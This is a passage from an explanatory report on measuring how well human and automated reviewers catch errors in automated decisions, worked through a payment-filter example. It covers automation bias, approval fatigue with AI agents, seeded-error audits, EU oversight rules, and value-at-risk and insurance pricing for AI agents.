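| 50% | 5% | 8% | 23% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 20% | 47% |

One in ten of the payments that the filter blocks is legitimate. Having clerks check every block would lose money if they caught fewer than 40% of these errors, even if they never released a thief's payment. But wrongly blocking a payroll costs $100,000. If the chance of that error were above 1 in 25,000, checking blocked payrolls would be worth the expense even if clerks caught only a fifth of the errors.

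### Rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task somewhat like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did, even though they could look at each picture for as long as they wanted.

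Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep answering "no tool" start answering faster and stop searching too soon. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff tested whether people instead notice the tool only after pressing the wrong key. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 pictures, and half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

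| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The second group initially missed 27% of the rarest tools, then corrected almost two-thirds of those misses. A payment company could copy this cheaply by giving clerks half a minute to undo a decision. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones, even when they could correct themselves.

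Experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancers, to the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during ordinary work.

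The two readings differed in setting as well as in the rarity of cancer, since one took place in a clinic and the other in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues doubt that the setting explains the gap, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. The sample was also small, with 50 cancers, so a measured miss rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 44%.

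Detection can fall much further for the rarest targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Trained professionals have more at stake than game players, so they may spot more than 27% of such rare items.

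Some of this decline is reasonable. Suppose a clerk notices an odd detail that is ten times as common in wrongly blocked payments as in fraudulent ones. If 10% of the payments she reviews are wrongly blocked, the detail raises the chance of an error to 53%, and she has good reason to ask the customer to confirm the payment. If only 1 in 10,000 is wrongly blocked, the same detail raises the chance to 0.1%, and she should ignore it. A reviewer who adjusts for rarity raises fewer false alarms but also misses more errors. Evans and colleagues found a similar trade-off, with 20% false alarms in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance.

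A detection rate therefore applies only to a particular reviewer and mix of cases. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers caught 81% of targets when 10% of pictures contained a target, which is close to the 80% assumed for clerks who review blocked payments. The same clerks would probably do far worse if they reviewed all one million daily payments, of which only 100 are errors. If they caught only 27% of those errors, the review would save $540 a day instead of $1,600, at a cost of $500,000. Reading payment records differs from searching pictures, so these rates are only rough guides.

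### Wrong suggestions

The volunteers who looked for tools worked without a machine's answer, but a clerk who opens a blocked payment already knows that the filter flagged it as fraud. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes in detail a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias.

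Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a category on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience of the radiologist | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
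|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If clerks behaved like the very experienced group, they would detect under 50% of errors, and if they behaved like the others, they would detect nearer 20%. Applying those figures directly is risky because of how the experiment was designed. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves, so the errors may not resemble those of a real product. Correct suggestions may also have helped the radiologists, in which case some of the gap comes from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Choosing the wrong category also does not always mean missing a cancer.

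A reviewer can also be wrong without any influence from the machine. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* therefore counts an error as automation bias only when a trainee's answer matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. Even that count includes some people who would have made the same mistake alone, so a comparison with unaided reviewers is still useful.

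People may follow a suggestion because they looked again or because they trust it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave reasons for changing their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their first judgment. When they changed only how confident they were, trust was the main reason. The second kind of change is worrying in a reviewer because it adds confidence without new evidence.

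Explaining a system's recommendations, a common way to help reviewers catch errors, can make them less accurate. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of machine recommendations. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Likewise, if a payment filter gives "unusual country" as its reason for a block, a clerk may accept the block instead of checking the customer's history.

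A more promising remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the system's. For payments, the company could mix blocked payments with approved ones and hide the filter's decision until the clerk has chosen. This takes longer, and adding approved payments makes wrong blocks rarer. If half the mix were approved payments, wrong blocks would fall from 10% of cases to 5%, which might reduce the improvement in detection from hiding the decision.

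### Haste, boredom and fatigue

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews experiments in which forcing people to slow down did not help them find rare targets, even though Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers answered about a quarter of a second faster in the run-up to a miss than before a success. Researchers tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs, and only one raised the detection rate. It interrupted the work with bursts of frequent targets and told people whether they had found them, but it also increased false alarms.

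Reviewers still need more time when they have too little to read the case. EDPS gives the example of social media moderators who must judge a post within seconds. Once reviewers have enough time to read the case, extra time may help little. According to Fleck and Mitroff, radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. The radiologists in the hospital study still missed nearly a third of the planted cancers.

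Boredom is harder to remove. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches in which either 10% or 50% of trials contained a target, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This fits Fleck and Mitroff's explanation, because a person whose mind has wandered is likely to press the usual key.

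A tired clerk needs fewer cases, but cutting a bored clerk's caseload could leave them just as inattentive. A bored clerk may instead need more cases that contain errors. Turan's simulation of a reviewer who tires after a fixed number of actions covers fatigue but not boredom.

### What an approval rate shows

AI agents that write code or edit files often ask the user's permission before an important step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests.

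A high approval rate can result from careless review or from careful review of requests that are nearly all harmless. Each hypothetical reviewer below receives 1,000 requests and approves 950.

| Reviewer | Requests that deserve refusal | Of those, refused | Harmless requests refused | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Overwhelmed | 200 | 50 | 0 | 25% |
| Refuses at random | 40 | 2 | 48 | 5% |

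The approval rate does give an upper limit on the detection rate:

detection rate ≤ share of requests refused / share that deserve refusal

If 20% of requests should be refused and a reviewer refuses 5%, the reviewer catches at most a quarter of the bad ones. A reviewer's approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of requests should be refused. The approval rate also depends on how often the agent asks. An agent that requests permission to read every file should get a higher approval rate than one that asks only before deleting something.

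The same problem affects a figure from Spain, where police use Viogén to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS reasonably asks whether the officers' judgment is independent. The 95% figure can't settle this, because if Viogén were right 95% of the time, an excellent officer would follow it about that often. Auditors would also need to know how many recommendations were wrong and whether officers rejected those more often than the others.

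An organization can estimate the missing share by having experts re-examine a random sample of approved requests. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of requests, and experts find that 2% of the approved ones deserved refusal. Then 1.9% of all requests were bad and got through. If all the refusals were justified, the detection rate is

5 / (5 + 1.9) ≈ 72%

If only half of the refusals were justified, the figure is 57%. The experts therefore need to check a sample of refusals too, preferably without knowing what the first reviewer decided.

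### Legal duties to provide oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in areas such as justice and education, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the people overseeing these systems must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override, reverse or disregard it. They must also remain alert to automation bias.

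The duty does not yet apply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that EU lawmakers in 2026 delayed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. They add that AI agents do not automatically count as high-risk, and they consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

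Critics argue that such duties can create false assurance. Mitchell and colleagues think that oversight rules barely cover whether people can realistically oversee each decision, and that heavy use of AI weakens the skills oversight requires. Someone who has let an agent write code for a year may be less able to spot a fault in that code. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that companies rely on users to keep AI systems safe without giving them the authority or resources to supervise. OpenAI, for example, told users of its agent that "you're always in control". These users may take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

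False assurance can also lead a company to accept a worse system. Suppose the payment company expects its clerks to catch 80% of errors, so it switches to a cheaper filter that makes twice as many. If the clerks catch only 50%, the errors harm 100 customers a day, as many as the better filter's errors would harm with no clerks.

In two government programs, reviewers had the formal power to intervene, but review failed because of working conditions that closer attention would not have fixed. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and too little training, and that some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised false welfare debts, many employees processed notices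 without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

EDPS takes its conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, real authority to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the decisions to be fair. Passi and Singh give similar conditions but stress that intervention depends on the others, because a pause button doesn't help a reviewer who cannot tell what the agent has done.

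Neither set of conditions lists speed separately, but decisions can come too fast even for a reviewer who meets all of them. A clerk with complete information and full authority, for example, could not review 12 payments a second. Passi and Singh partly address this by having users limit the agent's permissions before it starts and audit its records after it finishes. They also want builders to add pauses at selected points, which is similar to reviewing only decisions above a risk threshold.

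The critics' evidence is strongest against the assumption that a person in the process makes it safe, but it does not show that review is worthless. Clerks who catch half the errors in a risky group of payments may still save more than they cost, provided the company counts only the half they catch. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' accounts of how they supervise agents, which are weaker evidence than measured detection rates. Article 14 would be easier to enforce if companies had to report these rates, because inspectors can check a number more easily than they can check whether someone was vigilant.

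### Automated reviewers

A second program can check every decision before it takes effect without creating a queue, and it can check the millionth payment as reliably as the first. But it can also repeat the first program's mistakes.

Two checks that each miss 10% of errors together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same errors. The general formula is

missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

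A vendor's advertised detection rate of 90% is an average over all errors, but the company needs to measure the second check's rate on errors that the first check misses. If the first check misses 10% of errors and the second misses half of those, the pair misses 5%. Language models often give the same wrong answers, so one that checks another's work may well miss a large share of the errors the other missed.

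People and machines can also miss the same cases. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports on 1,760 readings in which AI read each mammogram first and a radiologist second. The radiologists missed 45 cancers, and the AI had also missed 32 (71%) of them. With the same overlap, two checks that each missed 10% of errors would together miss about 7%, much closer to the worst case than to the best. Most of the missed cancers were small or subtle, so they may have been hard for anyone or any system to detect.

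The AI had correctly marked the other 13 cancers, but the radiologists dismissed its warnings. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it means that a good automated check adds nothing if the person making the final decision ignores it. The radiologists knew that the first reader was an AI in seven of the 13 cases and did not know in the other six. This gives no sign that knowing made a difference, though 13 cases are too few to be sure.

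An automated check costs almost nothing per decision, so its main expense is false alarms. Suppose a second program could release blocked payments by itself and recognized half of the 100 daily errors, saving $1,000 a day. The blocks also include 900 fraudulent payments, and releasing one costs $200, so the program would lose money if it released more than about 0.6% of them.

It may do better by choosing which payments the clerks see. Suppose it marks 150 of the 1,000 blocks as doubtful, and these include 60 of the 100 errors. If the clerks catch half of the errors and release 1% of the fraudulent payments they review, the daily results would be as follows.

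| | Review all 1,000 blocks | Review the 150 doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 50 | 30 |
| Harm prevented | $1,000 | $600 |
| Cost of reviews and delay | $800 | $120 |
| Cost of released fraud | $1,800 | $180 |
| Net result | −$1,600 | +$300 |

The clerks might also catch more than half of the errors in the smaller group, because 40% of those payments are errors instead of 10%. But 40 wrongly blocked customers would never reach a clerk. If they all belonged to one group that both programs misjudge, such as people who send money abroad, the company would need to review a random sample of the unmarked blocks to find out.

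### Seeded errors

An organization can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by giving them cases with known errors. Evans and colleagues measured the radiologists this way, and they suggest making it a routine audit. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners learn immediately whether they found each one.

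The payment company could add ten seeded errors a day to the 1,000 real blocks, using old payments that it had wrongly blocked and later confirmed as legitimate. The clerks should not know which cases are tests, and the software must prevent a test decision from moving any money. The detection rate is then

seeded errors caught / seeded errors reviewed

After 25 days, with 250 seeded errors, the company could estimate a rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. At $0.50 a review, the test would cost $125 in clerks' time. The company could also seed confirmed fraudulent payments to measure how often clerks release them.

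Seeding can help to separate the causes of missed errors, if the company changes one condition at a time.

| Possible cause | Compare detection of seeded errors |
|---|---|
| Rarity | When errors are 1% of cases and when they are 10% |
| Time pressure | When the queue is short and when it is long |
| Fatigue | In the first and last hours of a shift |
| Automation bias | With the filter's decision hidden and with it shown |

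These comparisons take longer than a single measurement. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 70%, the company would need about 290 seeded errors under each condition. At ten a day, the total of 580 would take 58 days.

The company can use the same seeded errors to measure how often both reviewers miss the same one. Suppose clerks miss 75 of 250 seeded errors and an automated reviewer misses 60. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 18 of the errors, or 7%. If both actually miss 45, the pair lets through 18%, and the company should use that higher figure.

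Seeded errors can make reviewers look better than they are. Errors that a company has already discovered are probably easier to find than undiscovered ones. Adding many of them also makes errors less rare, which improves detection during the test. Evans and colleagues limited this effect by spreading their cases over nine months, but the added cases still raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%. A company that wanted results for very rare errors within a week would have to add enough of them to change the conditions it was trying to measure.

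It is less clear whether seeding also makes reviewers better. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn. In its experiments, scattering known targets through the work and giving feedback reduced this tendency, but mainly for targets of the same kind as those planted. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concludes that screening with inserted test cases did not detect more cancers than having two people screen each case. A company can therefore expect seeding to measure how well its reviewers catch errors, but should not rely on it to make them more attentive.

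Two reviewers can also be used to estimate the detection rate without seeds, if both check the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Suppose one clerk finds 60 wrongly blocked payments, another finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The first clerk found 40 of the second's 50, which suggests a detection rate of 80% and a total of 60/0.80, or 75 errors. This assumes that their misses are independent. If some errors are hard for everyone and the true total is 100, the first clerk's rate is 60%. Complaints from customers whose payments neither clerk released could help reveal errors that both missed, and the company could use the confirmed ones as seeds in the next test.

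## Combining the parts into a risk estimate and deciding what is acceptable

The payment filter's expected loss has three known sources.

| Source of loss | Expected number a year | Cost of each | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine errors | 36,500 | $20 | $730,000 |
| Severe errors | 3.65 | $100,000 | $365,000 |
| Faulty updates, if staff stop each in one hour | 0.52 | $250,000 | $130,000 |
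| Faulty updates, if staff stop each in eight hours | 0.52 | $2,000,000 | $1,040,000 |

The total is $1.225 million a year if staff stop every faulty update within an hour, and $2.135 million if they take eight hours. Having clerks check only the 150 most doubtful blocks each day would save a net $300 a day, or $109,500 a year.

An average year, however, is not a typical one. With a 1% chance that each weekly update is faulty, the chance of a year without any is

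0.99⁵² ≈ 59%

If faulty updates run for eight hours, a year without a faulty update costs about $1.1 million on average, and a year with one costs about $3.1 million. The overall average is $2.135 million, but fewer than one year in 10,000 would cost between $2 million and $2.7 million. A budget set at the average would leave money over in most years and be at least $590,000 short in the rest.

### Simulating a year

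Insurers handle this problem by modeling the number of losses and the size of each loss separately. A frequency distribution gives the probability of each possible number of events in a period, and a severity distribution gives the probability of each cost for a single event. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies this method to software subscriptions, where the seller charges a fixed fee without knowing how much each customer will use. The method also works for errors, because it needs only a count of events and a cost for each.

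Analysts usually start by modeling frequency with the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate. Gomes warns that it rarely fits data on software use, where counts vary more than it allows, and suggests alternatives such as the negative binomial distribution. For severity, the lognormal distribution suits costs that are mostly modest but occasionally very large.

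The payment company needs a severity distribution for its faulty updates, since staff will not always take the same time to stop them. Suppose they stop 80% within one hour and 15% in eight hours, while 5% run for 60 hours over a weekend. The average cost of a faulty update is then

0.80 × $250,000 + 0.15 × $2,000,000 + 0.05 × $15,000,000 = $1,250,000

Only one faulty update in 20 runs for a weekend, but these account for 60% of the average cost.

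To simulate a year, a computer decides at random whether each of the 52 updates is faulty and draws a stopping time for each one that is. It then draws the number of severe errors from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3.65. Finally, it adds $730,000 for routine errors, which vary by only about 1% from year to year if they are independent. Three simulated years might look like this:

| Faulty updates | Severe errors | Total loss |
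|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | $1,030,000 |
| One, stopped in an hour | 5 | $1,480,000 |
| One, running over a weekend | 4 | $16,130,000 |

The computer repeats this many times and sorts the totals, which gives the risk curve. A thousand repetitions would be too few, because only about 26 of the simulated years would include a weekend fault, and chance could easily make that 20 or 32. A hundred thousand repetitions take little longer on a modern computer and largely remove this problem.

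### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Two common measures summarize the high-loss end of the curve. The 95% value at risk is the total that losses exceed in only 5% of years. The 95% expected shortfall, also called tail value at risk or conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 5% of years.

| Time taken to stop a faulty update | Expected loss | 95% value at risk | 95% expected shortfall |
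|---|---|---|---|
| Always one hour | $1.2 million | $1.7 million | $1.9 million |
| Always eight hours | $2.1 million | $5.1 million | $5.9 million |
| Mixed (80% one hour, 15% eight hours, 5% a weekend) | $1.7 million | $3.3 million | $10.3 million |

The mixed case has a lower expected loss and value at risk than the case in which every fault lasts eight hours, but a much higher expected shortfall. The measures rank the cases differently because a weekend fault occurs in only 2.6% of years, so its loss falls beyond the 95th percentile, where the size of a loss doesn't affect the 95% value at risk. If a weekend fault cost $30 million instead of $15 million, the value at risk would still be $3.3 million, but the expected shortfall would rise to about $18 million.

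A company can also report a higher or lower value at risk by choosing a different percentage. In the mixed case, the 99% value at risk is $16.3 million, five times the 95% figure. Gomes uses value at risk to decide how much money a firm should hold in reserve. If the payment company had already budgeted for its expected loss, it would need another $1.5 million to cover its losses in 95% of years, or another $14.5 million to cover them in 99%.

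Expected shortfall includes the worst outcomes, but the company has the least data on these. A company with one faulty update in the past two years has probably never had one run over a weekend. Its figures of 5% and $15 million are then largely guesses, and most of the $10.3 million depends on them.

### Which inputs matter most

Suppose the company bases its estimate on one year of records for routine and severe errors and on its last 100 updates. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time across its 95% confidence range, starting from the mixed case. The range for weekend faults is a judgment, because the company has no data on them.

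| Input | Evidence | Plausible range | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine errors | 36,500 in a year | 36,100 to 36,900 a year | $1.74 million to $1.75 million |
| Severe errors | 4 in a year | 1.1 to 10.2 a year | $1.5 million to $2.4 million |
| Share of faults that run over a weekend | Judgment | 0% to 10% | $1.4 million to $2.1 million |
| Share of updates that are faulty | 1 in the last 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% | $1.1 million to $4.6 million |

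Routine errors contribute the most to the one-hour estimate, but the company already knows their rate so well that measuring it again would barely improve the total. Measuring the share of updates that are faulty would improve it far more. Faulty updates are also the better target for spending. Halving the routine error rate would save $365,000 a year, while releasing each update to 1% of payments first would cut the expected loss from faulty updates from $650,000 to $6,500 if the trial exposed every fault.

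Uncertainty about an input can make extreme years more likely even when the average stays the same. Suppose the company thinks the true chance of a faulty update is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of three or more faulty updates in a year rises from 1.5% to 3.4%, and the chance of none rises from 59% to 65%. A simulation can allow for this by drawing the fault rate at random before each simulated year. The resulting curve doesn't show how much of the spread comes from chance and how much comes from uncertainty about the fault rate, which better records could reduce.

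### How insurers price AI agents

An insurer has to turn an estimate like this into a price, and it loses money if the estimate is too low. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a formula for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human supervision:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor / (1 − profit margin)

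The first three terms give the expected loss, with exposure measured by how much the customer uses the system. The system factor adjusts for the system's safeguards, and the sector factor adjusts for the business it operates in. The accumulation factor accounts for the risk that one cause will lead many customers to claim at once. The payment company has an expected loss of $1.745 million. With system and sector factors of 1, an accumulation factor of 1.3 and a profit margin of 10%, its premium would be about $2.5 million.

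Trout and colleagues acknowledge that data on the cost of AI incidents is scarce, and they expect past claims to become outdated quickly as the technology changes. They therefore suggest that insurers estimate the probability of failure from tests that imitate real use, and the upper end of severity from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. This is sensible when there are no claims to study, but ordinary tests can miss rare failures, and worse failures may be possible than any the red team finds.

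Trout and colleagues' figures show why an insurer should charge by use. Between 2023 and 2025, their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while their index of use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, even though the number of incidents roughly quadrupled. Trout and colleagues caution that the data is too noisy for strong conclusions. Trout and two co-authors work for an AI insurance company, so they have a commercial interest in arguing for wider coverage.

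Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, price each task separately, using the customer's circumstances and a trace, or record, of the agent's actions. Their premium includes an explicit charge for bad outcomes:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × expected shortfall

Here θ is a proportional markup and λ sets the charge for tail risk, the risk of rare outcomes far worse than the average. For a full year of the payment filter, with θ at 0 and λ at 0.3, the formula gives a premium of $3.9 million if every fault lasts eight hours and $4.8 million in the mixed case, even though the mixed case has the lower average loss.

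Xu and colleagues tested their approach on 25,000 simulated tasks. Charging every customer the same price produced an average error of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 when the price reflected the customer, the task and the trace. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 a task and undercharged financial firms by up to $55,000. In a real market, low-risk customers would tend to leave, and the price for everyone else would rise.

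The size of that improvement is weak evidence of how well the method would work in practice. Xu and colleagues say no histories of settled claims exist yet for AI agents, so they calculated the losses with their own rules. These rules use much the same information as the more accurate price, which gives that price a built-in advantage. An expert audit accepted 295 of 300 labels produced by the rules, but Xu and colleagues say this does not confirm the dollar amounts. They present the results as a comparison of pricing policies, not as rates an insurer could charge.

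Accurate prices did not reduce losses or keep the simulated insurer solvent. Intervening before risky actions cut the expected shortfall by 72% on 1,000 real traces from coding agents. With λ at 1, the charge for tail risk raised the solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

### Many claims at once

Insurance normally works because a few customers have a bad year while most do not. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so a defect in one model could affect thousands of policyholders together. Xu and colleagues describe this with a common shock that occurs with probability *q*. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

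q(1 − q) × (average loss with the shock − average loss without it)²

Suppose customers lose $1,000 each in a normal year and $100,000 each in the one year in 100 when the shared model fails. The average annual loss is $1,990 per customer, with a standard deviation of about $9,850. Adding customers doesn't reduce that standard deviation, because the failure affects them all in the same year. An insurer that charged each customer $3,000 a year would make a profit in 99 years out of 100 and face ruin in the year the model failed.

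Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage. Trout and colleagues report that the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, filed optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, effective January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own versions, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. But as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that do not mention AI and may cover it by default. Insurers have also begun to sell dedicated AI policies, with limits of up to $50 million. They control the risk of simultaneous claims partly by excluding large failures of the underlying models.

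The standard exclusion defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". A payment filter that only produces a fraud score probably falls outside this definition, but an insurer could argue that a score is a response.

Policies also have to define what counts as one loss. Suppose the payment company's policy has a deductible of $10,000 per loss, and a faulty update wrongly blocks 12,500 payments at a cost of $20 each. If the update counts as one loss, the insurer pays $240,000. If each blocked payment counts as a separate loss, each falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They recommend that AI policies specify which errors count as one loss.

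### Four ways to set a limit

Even with an accurate estimate, the company must still decide whether to run the filter. The simplest test compares expected cost with expected benefit. If the filter stops 900 fraudulent payments a day at an average of $200 each, it prevents $65.7 million of fraud a year, nearly 38 times its expected loss of $1.745 million in the mixed case. The filter passes easily, although a better one might prevent as much fraud with fewer errors. The test also allows the company's gain to outweigh its customers' losses, which critics reject when the harm violates a person's rights.

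A company could instead limit the chance of a severe loss, for instance by requiring at most a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million in a year. The same filter fails this test because its chance of a weekend fault is 2.6%.

Suppose the company could end every long fault within eight hours by paying engineers $500,000 a year to work weekends. This would prevent a $13 million loss that has about a 2.6% chance of happening each year, saving an average of $338,000 a year. Weekend staffing therefore fails the cost-benefit test, but the company still needs it, or an equally effective measure, to meet the cap.

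Safety engineers often use a third test, which requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this test, some risks are intolerable whatever their benefits, and others are too small to need attention. For risks in between, the owner must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. The weekend staff would cost about one and a half times their expected saving, which is not grossly disproportionate, so the company should hire them. If they cost $5 million, the company could probably decline to hire them.

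| Test | Run the filter as it is? | Hire weekend staff for $500,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit exceeds expected cost | Yes | No |
| At most a 1% chance of losing over $10 million | No | Yes |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Not without the staff | Yes |

Each test has a weakness that the others partly cover. The cost-benefit test would allow a small chance of bankruptcy if the average gain were large enough. The cap does not account for how far a loss exceeds the limit, so a filter with a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion would pass. The third test depends on how an inspector or a court interprets "grossly".

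The EU's Code of Practice lets AI companies choose the limit but sets conditions for it. For each systemic risk, a company normally defines measurable tiers based on what its model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment, later changes in the model and safeguards that fail. The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, and it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. Its report to the regulator must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

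Tiers of capability would not suit a payment filter, because its risk depends mainly on how many payments it handles and how quickly staff stop a fault. The safety margin is easier to adapt, because the company could apply its cap to the upper end of its range, where 5.4% of updates are faulty. The chance of a weekend fault is then 13% a year, far above the cap. With weekend staff, the chance of losing more than $10 million falls to about 0.1%, so the filter passes even at the 5.4% rate.

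### False precision

Critics argue that such calculations make guesses look like measurements. An expected loss of $1,745,000 looks accurate to the nearest thousand dollars, but uncertainty about faulty updates alone could put the true figure anywhere from $1.1 million to $4.6 million. Managers may remember the single number without the range. They may also forget that the calculation covers only the hazards someone thought to list.

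The usual reply is that other people can check a range and its stated assumptions. If the chance that an update is faulty is 1%, the probability of five or more faulty updates in a year is about 1 in 5,700. A company that had such a year would know its assumption was almost certainly wrong. If it had only called the risk "low", it could keep that description whatever happened.

The early history of nuclear insurance supports both sides. Trout and colleagues report that insurers put the frequency of serious accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, while a government report put it at one in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude, despite having very little data. The government's figure shows how misleading a confidently stated number can be. But researchers could tell which estimate was better only because both groups had given numbers.

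### What risk matrices lose

A risk matrix avoids exact figures by sorting risks into a grid, with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. The bands may be ranges of figures or only words, such as "unlikely" and "high". Matrices are quick to complete and can help a company sort a long list of hazards before it has any data.

Sorting risks into bands discards much of the information the company needs later. Suppose one cell covers probabilities from 1% to 10% a year and losses from $1 million to $10 million. A risk at the low end of both ranges has an expected loss of $10,000 a year, and a risk at the high end of both has an expected loss of $1 million a year, but they receive the same rating.

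The matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. A 9% chance of losing $9 million has an expected loss of $810,000. An 11% chance of losing $1.1 million has an expected loss of $121,000, but it falls into the next probability band and may receive a higher rating.

For a system that makes many decisions, the result also depends on how the company divides up its risks. One wrongly blocked payment costs $20 and looks negligible in any matrix, but a year of them costs $730,000. Similarly, a company that listed each weekly update separately would have 52 entries with a 1% probability of a fault, although the chance of at least one faulty update in a year is 41%. Ratings such as "unlikely" and "negligible" can't be added, so the company can't calculate the yearly total unless it also records its estimated probability and loss beside each rating.
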